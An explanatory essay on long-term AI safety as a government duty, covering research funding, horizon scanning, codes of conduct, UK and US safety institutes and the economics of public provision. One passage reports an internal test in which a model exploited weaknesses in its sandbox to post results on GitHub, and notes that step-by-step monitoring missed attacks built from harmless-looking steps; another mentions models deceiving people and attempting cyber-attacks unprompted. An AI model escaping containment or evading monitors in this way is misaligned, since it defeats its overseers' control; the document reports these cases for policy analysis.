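# Long-term AI safety as a government responsibility: research funding, horizon scanning and codes of conduct

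## What long-term AI safety is and how it reached government

Long-term AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable than today's, including systems that people cannot control. The subject appeared in two White House documents in 2016 and in the UK's national AI strategy in 2021. Since 2023, several governments have run public institutes that study the risks of advanced AI. Governments have mainly funded safety research, looked ahead for early signs of danger, and encouraged developers to adopt codes of safe conduct. Even people who think the danger is real disagree about how much of this work governments should do.

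Much of the research concerns alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. A programmer has to turn a human goal into instructions that a computer can follow, and the two may not match. The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, published in October 2016 by NITRD, the US government's computing research programme, lists this problem as "goal misspecification". Suppose a company tells an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) to reduce the number of open customer complaints, and the agent closes the complaints without answering them. The count falls, but the customers are no better off. A manager would soon notice this, but safety researchers worry about systems capable enough to do great damage before anyone notices, or to get around people's attempts to correct them.

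The definition leaves open whose intentions count. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *RFI Response* (2022), a submission to the White House, argues that a system built to support one individual needs a fundamentally different design from one built to support society as a whole. A system aligned with a fraudster's intentions could help commit fraud, so alignment is only part of safety.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Officials writing in 2016 and 2021 referred instead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) uses the term for a "notional" future system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The Council, which coordinates science policy across the US federal government, contrasted AGI with the "narrow"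 systems of the time, which each did one kind of task, such as translation or image recognition.

### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Severe harm from AI could come about by three routes, and they call for different remedies.

Misuse is the deliberate use of a system to do harm. Peter Kyle, then the UK's Technology Secretary, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples in a letter to a parliamentary committee chair about the renaming of the UK's AI institute (Kyle 2025). In an accident, a system fails although nobody wanted harm, and people can still switch it off or repair it. The National Science and Technology Council was thinking mostly of accidents in 2016, when it described the move from the "closed world" of the laboratory to an open one where unpredictable things happen. A driverless car, for example, may meet a rare situation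 its training data did not contain. In a loss of control, a system acts against people's intentions and they can no longer stop or correct it.

The boundary between accident and loss of control is not sharp, because the same fault in a misaligned agent is an accident while its operators can intervene and a loss of control once they cannot. Officials distinguish more firmly between misuse and other risks. In a February 2025 statement to Parliament (Parallel Parliament, 2025), Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility that risks will come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users.

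In 2016 "long-term" described how far off AGI was expected to be. The Council thought it very unlikely that machines would match the breadth of human intelligence within 20 years, and put AGI at least decades away. On 12 October 2026, ten years to the day after the Council's covering letter, the UK government announced that it was preparing for serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). By then British government testers had watched models attempt cyber-attacks and deceive people without being told to, as described in Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI*.

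"Long-term" therefore describes what a system can do more than when it will arrive. Policymakers now use the term chiefly for loss of control, but also for any misuse or accident that only more capable systems would make possible. Ministers increasingly avoid it and talk of "serious" or "frontier" risks instead.

### Research funding, horizon scanning and codes of conduct

Governments pay for research when they expect companies to do too little of it. Markets supply too little of what economists call public goods, which benefit people whether or not they paid for them. A related idea is the externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision that caused it. In 2016 the Council applied this reasoning to basic AI research, because everyone benefits from it but only the firm that does the work pays. The Council cited economic studies that put research spending at between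 a quarter and a half of the level that would be best for growth. That estimate covers research of every kind and concerns only economic growth, so it doesn't measure any shortfall in safety research. NITRD's plan similarly gave particular attention to areas "that industry is unlikely to address". The US government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research and development of all kinds in 2015.

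Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of future risks and opportunities, to inform current decisions. Scanners often track an indicator, a measured quantity treated as a sign of approaching risk, such as the length of task a model can complete. The Council discussed using repeated surveys of experts, forecasting tournaments that reward accurate predictions, and analysis of trends in patents and publications. It also asked researchers which milestones might show that AGI was approaching. Some would watch for success at broad, loosely structured tasks, such as a robot doing all routine housework as well as a person. Others would look for a single method that replaced several specialised ones. A third group pointed to particular technical problems, above all transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned in one task to a different one.

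The Council noted that in one of the largest reviews of past technology forecasts, those looking more than ten years ahead had rarely done better than a coin flip. It also warned that monitoring would become harder if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive. It recommended that industry keep government informed of general progress, including the likelihood of reaching a milestone soon.

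A code of conduct is a written set of rules for responsible behaviour that a group adopts, voluntarily or under law. In AI the best-known kind is the safety framework, a developer's published policy stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Governments also write codes. UK ministers told Parliament that they had published a code of practice for the cyber security of AI and hoped to base a global standard on it. Writing the rules is probably easier than keeping them relevant as the technology changes and getting developers to adopt them, two problems with AI standards that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute identified. To encourage adoption, the institute favoured certification. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company follows its own rules, and a certificate gives them some evidence, much as the EnergyStar label does for household appliances.

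### Official recognition, 2016 to 2026

The two American documents of October 2016 combined interest in the research with reluctance to make policy. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the Council concluded that concerns about super-intelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified: dealing with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible, and investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. This argument is much weaker if more capable systems fail in new ways, or arrive before people have learned enough from present ones. A scientist who had written a book on super-intelligent machines in 2002 objected at the time in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, published by SSEC, a University of Wisconsin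 research centre. The complaint was that officials had underestimated the technology and so made weak recommendations on transparency.

The companion research plan was more specific. One short passage, headed "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment", deals with systems that might rewrite their own software, a process called recursive self-improvement. NITRD asked for research on four things:

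- architectures that check whether a system still behaves consistently with its designers' original goals;
- ways of confining a system while people evaluate it;
- "value learning", in which a system infers what its users want;
- value frameworks that provably survive a system's changes to itself.

The passage has no budget or timetable, but later administrations continued the plan. The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) followed a 2019 edition, reaffirmed its eight strategies and added a ninth on international collaboration.

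British officials came to the subject more slowly. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces UK concern about catastrophic risks to around 2012, when systems from companies such as London-based DeepMind began to impress observers. Regulators and legislators were focused on bias, privacy and the power of large technology firms. A House of Lords committee considered superintelligence in 2018 and decided that the real risks and opportunities were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". The next year Prime Minister Boris Johnson spoke to the UN General Assembly about "pink-eyed terminators", but Ritchie and colleagues found that no policy immediately followed.

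The change came in September 2021 with the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021). Ministers declared there that the government takes "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. They also made clear that their first focus was on systems that already existed. Most of the document is about skills, investment and growth, and the section on long-term risk takes up about a page near the end. Even so, it contains commitments that someone could later check:

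- to set up medium- and long-term horizon scanning functions to raise awareness of AI safety within government, an item on the six-month list;
- to coordinate an accurate assessment of long-term safety and risks across departments, including a look at the government's own technical expertise;
- to monitor progress in AI in a "more precise and timely" way;
- to work with national security officials, the defence establishment and leading researchers on anticipating and preventing catastrophic risks.

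The monitoring had a precedent in the United States, where the Council had recommended in 2016 that a federal subcommittee track AI milestones and report regularly to senior officials. But the Council wanted concerns about super-intelligent AI to have little effect on current policy, whereas British ministers gave their own Office for AI the task of assessing long-term risks. The strategy attached no money to these commitments. In a statement, Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked on catastrophic risk at Oxford and Cambridge respectively, commended ministers for recognising a responsibility to anticipate and manage these risks and asked for funding in the coming Spending Review.

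Concern about advanced AI grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In November 2023 the UK hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which Ritchie and colleagues say 27 countries attended. The Lords committee had suggested holding a summit on AI ethics in London by the end of 2019. The government also launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the first publicly backed body of its kind according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. Its founding remit ranged from bias and misinformation to the extreme case of "humanity losing control of AI completely", as quoted in Jackson's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* (2025). AISI tests models in cooperation with their developers and has no power to approve or ban them. The Biden administration also set up a US AI Safety Institute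 in November 2023, and Canada and Australia now have their own institutes.

Both original institutes changed their names in 2025. Kyle announced on 14 February that AISI would become the AI Security Institute, with a new team on criminal misuse, and the government stated that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Many commentators took this as a retreat from safety. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* instead criticises the government for turning towards military and security uses of frontier models that themselves carry serious cyber vulnerabilities. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. Ten days after the announcement he warned Parliament about risks from the models themselves, which supports his claim on loss of control, but the institute's remit no longer included social harms.

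The American change went deeper. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). It stayed within NIST, the federal standards agency, which described it as industry's primary point of contact in government for testing and joint research (NIST, 2025). Lutnick wanted its evaluations to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). The word "demonstrable" matters because nobody can fully demonstrate a danger from systems that have not been built. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard, saw a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to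 innovation, speed and competitiveness.

By October 2026, AISI was testing the newest frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, and the UK government was drawing up procedures for incidents involving AI agents. AISI's access was not secure. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, cited earlier reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending a US review.

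### The positions and the facts in dispute

Some policymakers regard the safety of future AI systems as a public duty, like flood defence or disease control. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, came close to this view in October 2026 when he called keeping the country safe the government's "first responsibility", in a speech covered in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Others would limit the state's role to national security and leave the rest to developers, who know their systems best. Some critics think attention to future systems draws effort away from people whom AI already harms, for example through biased decisions. Others fully accept the long-term danger but think research grants and voluntary codes are too weak to address it, and want governments to go straight to binding limits.

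Values account for part of this disagreement, especially over how to weigh present people's claims against a possible catastrophe. A good deal of it turns on questions of fact:

- Would companies do enough safety research without public money? If they would, grants may only produce crowding out, in which public money replaces private spending that would have happened anyway.
- Can officials detect new dangers early enough to be useful, and do ministers act on the warnings?
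- Do developers keep to voluntary codes when doing so costs them money or time, and do such codes prepare the way for law or delay it?
- Can a public body keep expert staff and an independent judgement while it depends on the companies it examines for access to their models?

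## The case for treating it as a public duty

People who regard AI safety as a public duty argue that companies will do too little of it, that courts and customers cannot make them do enough, and that protecting citizens is the state's job in any case. An early statement of this view is the Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief by Nick Beckstead, Nick Bostrom and five colleagues, mostly at Oxford. They discussed advanced AI alongside engineered pathogens, deliberate changes to the climate and home manufacture of weapons, because each might cause a global catastrophe. Two of the seven adapted the argument for British officials in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014), a chapter in the evidence volume of the Government Chief Scientific Adviser's annual report. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience,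 a British think tank, later published *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), which put prices on many of its proposals.

### Why companies would do too little

Safety knowledge is a public good. If a laboratory publishes a reliable way to tell whether a model is deceiving its testers, every other developer can use it, but the laboratory earns only what its own customers will pay for the improvement. The Future of Humanity Institute brief also describes the end result, a lower risk of global catastrophe, as a global public good.

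Some safety work pays for itself, because customers want models that follow instructions and don't embarrass them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancellations. Competition generally led the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider could still spend too little, because the agencies' fees did not reflect the full benefit of its safety spending. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, where much more of the harm would fall on people who are not customers.

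A company can also keep a safety discovery to itself, which leaves its rivals' models no safer. Public funders can require grant recipients to publish their findings, and can wait longer for results. The *Expert Survey* (2025) of research priorities in AI reliability and security concludes that some important but difficult problems, such as securing the supply chain, may need the large, long-term investment that governments usually provide.

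Liability law is the usual way to make a company pay for harm to strangers, but a company can lose no more than it owns. If a firm worth $1tn caused $100tn of damage, its victims could recover at most 1% of their losses, and the firm would have little reason to worry about the rest. Lawyers call such a firm "judgment-proof". Smaller claims are difficult too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice when developers, application builders and users all share responsibility.

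Some legal scholars think they can fix this. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes an approach borrowed from nuclear power. Developers would be liable for catastrophic accidents up to a limit, whether or not they had been careless, and would have to carry insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect them. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) describes a proposal by Weil for losses too large to insure. Courts would add punitive damages for smaller harms that are correlated with the uninsurable ones. A developer whose agent escaped and did $10m of damage might pay far more than that, because the same fault could have led to something much worse. This works only if smaller accidents happen before the large one and juries can judge how closely the two are related.

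Firms may also take more care than the simple theory predicts. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) draws on a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which a bankrupt firm loses its future profits as well as its present assets. A firm whose main bankruptcy risk is an accident may take more care than is economically efficient. If its main risk is poor sales, it takes less care than its limited assets alone would suggest. AI developers that spend heavily before they earn revenue are probably closer to the poor-sales case. However, Evans and Gilpatric had pollution in mind, and a safer AI product may sell better.

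When a firm cannot pay for the harm it causes, the public usually does. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* describes the state as society's insurer of last resort, because no government can credibly promise to leave disaster victims without help or let a critical industry collapse. The government therefore has its own financial interest in preventing disasters. That interest does not extend to human extinction, since no government would be left to pay.

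A race between AI developers can lead them to release models before testing them. Two developers might each consider delaying a new model by three months to test it. If both wait, neither loses customers to the other. If only one waits, its rival releases an untested model and takes some of its customers. Each may therefore release at once, even though both would have preferred to wait. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this pressure on companies and a similar one on countries, which may hesitate to adopt safety measures that their competitors lack. Economists have studied formal models of such races since at least 2016, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026).

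Public research would ease the competitive pressure on developers if it made testing quicker and cheaper, but a developer could still gain by skipping the tests. That pressure is therefore at least as good a reason for rules that bind every competitor as it is for research grants.

Nobody has measured the resulting shortfall well. The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, and relied on economic theory and evidence from other fields.

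### Future people and the duty to protect

People not yet born have a large interest in avoiding a global catastrophe, but they cannot vote, sue or buy anything. The Future of Humanity Institute brief therefore calls protection from such risks an "intergenerational public good". It adds that short election cycles give politicians little incentive to provide it.

Official accounting can make the neglect worse. Ord and colleagues criticised the UK Treasury's discount rate, the percentage by which it marks down future costs and benefits for each year of delay. At the standard 3.5%, £1bn of damage 30 years from now counts as about £356m today. Part of the rate reflects a simple preference for having things sooner, and *Future Proof* recommends setting that part to zero. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) similarly objects that risk assessments rarely give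 any value to the existence of future generations.

Governments have these failings as much as markets do. Someone therefore needs to represent future people, but ministers may not do it well unless the rules change. For this reason, the 2014 brief recommends that governments build accountability to future generations into new institutions.

A government's duty to protect its citizens does not depend on any market failure. The UK Government's *Resilience Strategy Call for Evidence* cites the 2021 review of defence and foreign policy, which described the safety of UK nationals as the government's first duty. Kanishka Narayan applied the same principle to AI in October 2026 by referring to a "first responsibility". Most people who want a narrower role for the state would accept the principle but disagree about what it requires. Advocates of a broader role point to things only states can do,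 such as compelling a company to act or negotiating with other states. *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023) argues that the UK cannot protect its population alone, because harm from AI crosses borders, so governments must lead the international response.

A duty is of limited use without the means to carry it out. According to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience concluded in September 2025 that the UK government lacked the powers it would need to step in during an AI crisis.

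### What the advocates asked for

The 2014 brief proposes that governments pay scientists to investigate the dangers of their own fields, add unprecedented risks to horizon scanning and national risk registers, and encourage a safety culture like that of the nuclear industry. Governments have since acted in all three areas. For AI in particular, the brief suggests subsidising secure virtual environments where developers could test new systems.

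*Future Proof* appeared during the Covid-19 pandemic and presents its proposals as an "insurance policy for Britain". Ord and colleagues asked for £35m a year of computing power for socially useful AI projects and safety research, £1.5m to bring technical experts into government, £600,000 to track AI progress and £200,000 to stress-test computer and AI systems. They also asked for more money for technical safety research but did not name a sum. The other items total £37.3m a year. They compare this with the cost of Covid-19, which they put at over £300bn in 2020 alone, based on a £339bn rise in the forecast government deficit.

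By simple division, the £37.3m would pay for itself even if it reduced the yearly chance of a £339bn loss by only about one in 9,000. But the cost of the pandemic shows how expensive a disaster can be, not that computing grants and a few dozen experts would prevent one.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that $2bn of safety work would cut the chance of a $100tn loss by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.9%. Society's expected gain would be 0.001 × $100tn, or $100bn, which is fifty times the cost. A firm with $1tn at stake would have an expected gain of only 0.001 × $1tn, or $1bn, so it would not pay $2bn for the work.

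The result changes with the probability:

| Cut in the chance of the loss (percentage points) | Expected gain to society | Expected gain to the firm | Outcome for $2bn of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500bn | $5bn | The firm pays without help |
| 0.2 | $200bn | $2bn | The firm breaks even |
| 0.1 | $100bn | $1bn | Worth doing, but the firm will not pay |
| 0.01 | $10bn | $100m | Worth doing, but the firm will not pay |
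| 0.002 | $2bn | $20m | Society breaks even |
| 0.001 | $1bn | $10m | Not worth doing |

Public money is not justified below 0.002 percentage points, or one chance in 50,000, because the work costs more than it is worth to anybody. Nor is it justified above 0.2 points, because the firm would do the work anyway and a grant would only replace the firm's own spending.

Who pays also matters. If five firms each had $1tn at stake, they could split the $2bn bill at $400m apiece, and each would gain $1bn from a 0.1-point cut in the risk. They would not need the state, as long as none of them held back in the hope that the other four would pay. A national government has a similar problem. If its citizens would bear 3% of the loss and it counted nobody else, it would have $3tn at stake. A 0.1-point cut would be worth $3bn to it, just enough to justify the expense. A 0.05-point cut would be worth $1.5bn,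 so it would refuse, although the world as a whole would gain $50bn. Beckstead and Ord argue, without giving figures, that even a large country acting in its citizens' interests may spend too little. The public-good argument is therefore strongest for programmes that several governments fund together.

The Future of Humanity Institute brief estimates the expected loss from a technological catastrophe at no less than $200bn a year, by multiplying the damage it would do by its annual probability. At a 3% discount rate, gross world product of $70tn a year gives all future economic activity a present value of more than $2,000tn, and the brief assumes that a catastrophe would destroy a tenth of this. It puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% over the century, based on a survey of participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global risks, and spreads this evenly to get 0.1% a year.

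That sum is the value of removing the whole risk from every dangerous technology, not only AI. A programme that removed a hundredth of that risk would be worth $2bn a year, but the brief does not estimate how much any programme would remove.

### Counting only people alive today

Some supporters of long-term safety care most about the many people who might live in the future. The 2014 brief quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate of some 500 trillion if humanity lasted another ten million years. The case for acting does not require such figures, which many people find hard to base policy on. At a 3% discount rate, about 87% of the value in the brief's own calculation comes from the next 70 years, which many children now at school will live to see.

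Counting lives instead of money gives a similar answer. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of attempts to stop a particle collider that some people feared would destroy the Earth, multiplies a standard value of $5m per life by the number of people on the planet. For 8 billion people the total is $40,000tn, or 400 times the loss in the worked example, without counting future generations. On the same basis, a country of 70 million people would lose $350tn. Even if its government counted only those people, it could justify spending $2bn on work that cut the chance of losing them all by about one in 175,000.

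These totals show only that concern for living people can be reason enough for a government to consider a very small risk of extinction. They are not budgets, because economists derive the value of a life from what people will pay to avoid small risks, and no one could pay hundreds of times the world's annual output.

Counting future generations makes a great difference when a government compares human extinction with a disaster that kills most people but from which humanity could recover, or when the danger lies more than a lifetime away. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* first considers immediate deaths, then separately asks what future lives should add. It argues that policy on future lives should follow the majority view, whatever that turns out to be.

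### Objections and replies

One objection is that nobody can estimate the probabilities. Humanity's survival record provides a rough check for natural disasters, but there is no such record for AI. Humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries, and Beckstead and Ord calculate that we would have had less than a 2% chance of doing so if nature carried a one-in-500 risk of extinction each century. In a 2012 survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, respondents put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome from human-level AI at 8%. Beckstead and Ord warned against taking this at face value, because only 29 people replied and experts at building AI systems are not experts at predicting their effects on society. In 2009, a panel of about 20 leading AI researchers was sceptical of radical outcomes but still wanted more research on how complex systems behave.

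Beckstead and Ord concluded that no one could rule the danger out, and that this justified further investigation. Their reply is a good argument for research and horizon scanning, which are cheap and may reduce the uncertainty, but a weaker one for costly restrictions. The break-even figures help a little, because a minister does not need to know whether a programme cuts the risk by 0.01 or 0.1 points if both are far above 0.002. But someone still has to judge what the programme will achieve, which may be harder than estimating the danger.

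A second complaint is that this reasoning would justify any expense, because a large enough loss outweighs even the smallest probability. Some calculations do justify very large sacrifices. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who weighs economic growth against the chance that AI destroys humanity. The planner would give up at least 10% of all consumption every year to avoid even a risk of about 1%, the low end of AI experts' estimates, and almost everything to avoid certain extinction.

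Those figures describe what safety would be worth if society could buy it. A finance ministry has to estimate what the next $2bn will achieve, which should be less as the best ideas are used up and trained people become scarce. Beckstead and Ord also call for action only on risks with a "sufficient baseline of scientific plausibility". The funding test in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* also counts the harm caution can do, by subtracting the services that people lose when research delays a better system.

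The reply answers the objection about unlimited spending, but it is still hard to tell which spending is justified. In the worked example, raising the loss from $100tn to $40,000tn lowers society's break-even point from one chance in 50,000 to one in 20 million, and nobody can tell whether a research grant meets that standard. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner suggested that people may demand no compensation for tiny risks. *The Black Hole Case* replies that a life is worth the same however small the chance of losing it. Governments can avoid settling this argument by prioritising programmes that are worthwhile even on modest estimates of the loss.

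The strongest objection to the argument is that a market failure does not show that government will do better. Beckstead and Ord themselves observed that this kind of regulation puts concentrated costs on industry for benefits that are widely spread and largely invisible, and called this "a classic recipe for regulatory failure". Governments have also misjudged more familiar dangers. According to Ord and colleagues, the latest UK risk register at the time they wrote estimated that a new infectious disease other than influenza might cause up to 100 deaths, and the pandemic influenza strategy included no plans for a lockdown. In the United States, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* finds that the federal flood insurance programme has struggled to set prices that match the risk, while the terrorism and nuclear schemes charged roughly flat rates without trying to match them to risk.

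Defenders reply that there is no working market to take the place of public provision. Traders can price an unfamiliar risk to a company, even if only a few of them have studied it. But no one trades in the prevention of global catastrophe, so governments have to agree on what it is worth or leave most of it undone. Public schemes have also achieved some of their aims despite their faults. The American terrorism and nuclear programmes both led companies to buy more private insurance, as their designers intended.

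How much accuracy and technical expertise a government needs depends on what it is trying to do. An official can fund ten research teams and be wrong about seven of them, provided the others produce something useful. But an official who limits what developers may build has to get the limit right, and needs staff who understand the technology well enough to defend it.

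## The case for a narrower role: national security and industry leadership

Many people who want governments to protect citizens from AI still think the state should do much less than *Future Proof* and the 2014 brief proposed. Some would limit it to national security, where it would test models for cyber, biological and military risks and watch what rival countries build, leaving broader questions alone. Others would let developers lead. The Trump administration uses both arguments, but neither depends on the other. A general with little faith in the companies might want the power to stop a dangerous release, while a libertarian who trusts them might not want anyone to have it.

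### The security-first argument

The UK and US governments gave different reasons for renaming their AI institutes in 2025. Kyle tied security to growth, writing in *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025) that none of the government's plans for an AI industry is possible unless the country can mitigate the risks. Ian Hogarth, the UK institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start (Security Matters), but its original remit was wider.

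Lutnick was promising less interference, rather than the greater protection Kyle promised. In a statement quoted by CIO Dive, he complained that officials had imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He also asked the renamed US institute to look for "malign foreign influence" through rivals' AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast.

One good reason for a narrow remit is that governments keep secret much of the knowledge needed to test for national security risks. To find out whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent, for example, a tester has to know which steps usually defeat amateurs. A narrow remit also attracts less political opposition. Almost everyone wants the state to stop terrorists from making pathogens, but people disagree about what counts as a biased answer, so an institute that leaves bias alone gives a new government less reason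 to close it. The US institute survived a hostile administration, although it lost its name and part of its remit.

The White House set out the American version in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. Most of its 90 or so actions are about faster innovation, more data centres and power stations, and exports of American technology. It also assigns US CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and to assess rivals' models.

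The plan also supports three kinds of research that safety researchers had long wanted:

- interpretability, which means working out why a model produced a particular output;
- control, which means keeping a system within limits even if it does not cooperate;
- robustness, which means keeping a system reliable when conditions change or someone tries to trick it.

The White House wanted DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to lead this programme with US CAISI and the National Science Foundation, because armed forces cannot rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 followed the same reasoning. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists among its aims that AI systems in military and intelligence use should be "robust, steerable, controllable". Officials with no interest in long-term AI safety as such had arrived at part of its research agenda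 by considering military needs.

In October 2026, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, became head of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates federal AI policy. "The American people want to know the government is the cop on the beat," he said on 17 October, in an interview reported by MeriTalk (2026). He told developers whose products hack into websites that "you are responsible", and said the task force was considering compulsory incident reports. But in an earlier interview, covered in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he rejected a pause in development and argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with harm from AI.

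A police officer mostly acts after an offence, which is too late for a catastrophe whose damage no company could pay for. Compulsory incident reports would help, because officials could learn from small failures before a large one. Clayton also compared his approach to aviation, where he said the United States had promoted flying and safety together. That comparison supports a larger role for the state than he proposed, since federal officials certify an airliner's design before it carries passengers.

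Security-first policy does not always mean lighter regulation, because a government that confines itself to national security can still use some of its strongest legal powers, at short notice and with little explanation. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, and the company temporarily disabled two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at officials' request before releasing it. Both companies called the demands excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

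### Loss of control is a security problem too

Security is hard to separate from loss of control because an AI agent can attack a computer system without anyone telling it to. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) recounts a case that OpenAI described in July 2026. During an internal test, an unreleased model had conflicting instructions about where to post its results. One instruction named GitHub, a public website for sharing code, but OpenAI was running the model in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the wider internet. The model spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in the sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub.

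If an agent broke into a hospital's network in this way, the hospital would suffer as much as if a criminal had ordered the attack, but the remedies are different. A company can make misuse harder by checking its customers and refusing dangerous requests. Neither precaution would have stopped OpenAI's model, because the user was OpenAI and the request was harmless. Testers therefore need to know what a model does when nobody asks it to attack anything, as well as how capable it is of attacking. Alignment research is also needed to find out why it behaves that way.

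American officials have accepted much of this. At its first meeting, the Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control" (Hashim and Irwin, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, 2026). In December 2026 the companies that had signed the White House Accord, a voluntary safety agreement, promised controls to stop models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways" (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, has also kept a broad brief. It describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

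The remaining disagreement is about timing. A security agency that waited for "demonstrable" risks, in Lutnick's phrase, would have had little reason to study escapes before an agent escaped. A defender of the narrow remit can reply that without some such test, agencies will spend their budgets on every imaginable danger. That is a fair reason to make weapons tests the priority, but not to leave out research on control. Control methods may take years to develop, and officials would need them as soon as the danger became demonstrable.

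### The industry-led argument

Vice-President J. D. Vance gave the best-known speech for this side at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, three days before Kyle renamed the British institute. He told the other leaders that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He did not dismiss every safety concern, but he suspected that large companies that ask for safety rules may want protection from smaller competitors.

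Developers have the models, the computing power and most of the people who understand them. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* takes the argument for industry leadership furthest. It claims that nobody in government can or should try to work out how to regulate AI, so the companies causing the disruption will have to frame the rules. Critics of industry control accept part of this argument. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by three former and current policy specialists, observes that the expertise needed to test frontier models has increasingly moved into private companies.

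Early rules can also lock in bad practice. After the escape at OpenAI, the company concluded that its evaluations had missed the dangers of agents that work for long periods. It also found that scanning each step separately was not enough, because a model could build an attack from steps that each looked harmless, so it began to monitor whole tasks instead. Had Congress required step-by-step scanning a year earlier, companies might have spent their money on complying with a method that no longer worked. Lawmakers can avoid this by writing a general duty into law and leaving the tests to a body that can change them quickly. The argument is therefore stronger against detailed statutes than against regulation in general.

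The third reason is competition with China. An executive order of December 2025, published in the Federal Register (2025), describes the United States as in a race with adversaries and argues that its companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win. The order particularly criticises state laws, which it says subject companies to 50 different sets of rules. Clayton argues that being first is also safer. He told the Wall Street Journal that "Not being first increases the identified, and unidentified, risks", as quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). When the Chinese company Moonshot released a model in July 2026 that rivalled the best American ones, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks blamed America for "tying itself in knots" over government approval of models.

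A lead in AI can make a country safer if the country uses the extra time to work on safety. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the United States to extend its lead over China partly to buy time for managing risks. If American companies were a year ahead, they could stop for six months to fix a dangerous fault and still be first. If they used the whole year to build something more powerful, they would meet the next danger earlier and no better prepared. The Strategist's *How to win the artificial general intelligence race and not end humanity* (2023) argued that democracies should stay ahead of China but also have laws allowing regulators to shut down exceptionally risky projects. It warned of a "Pyrrhic victory", in which the winner's own system causes the catastrophe.

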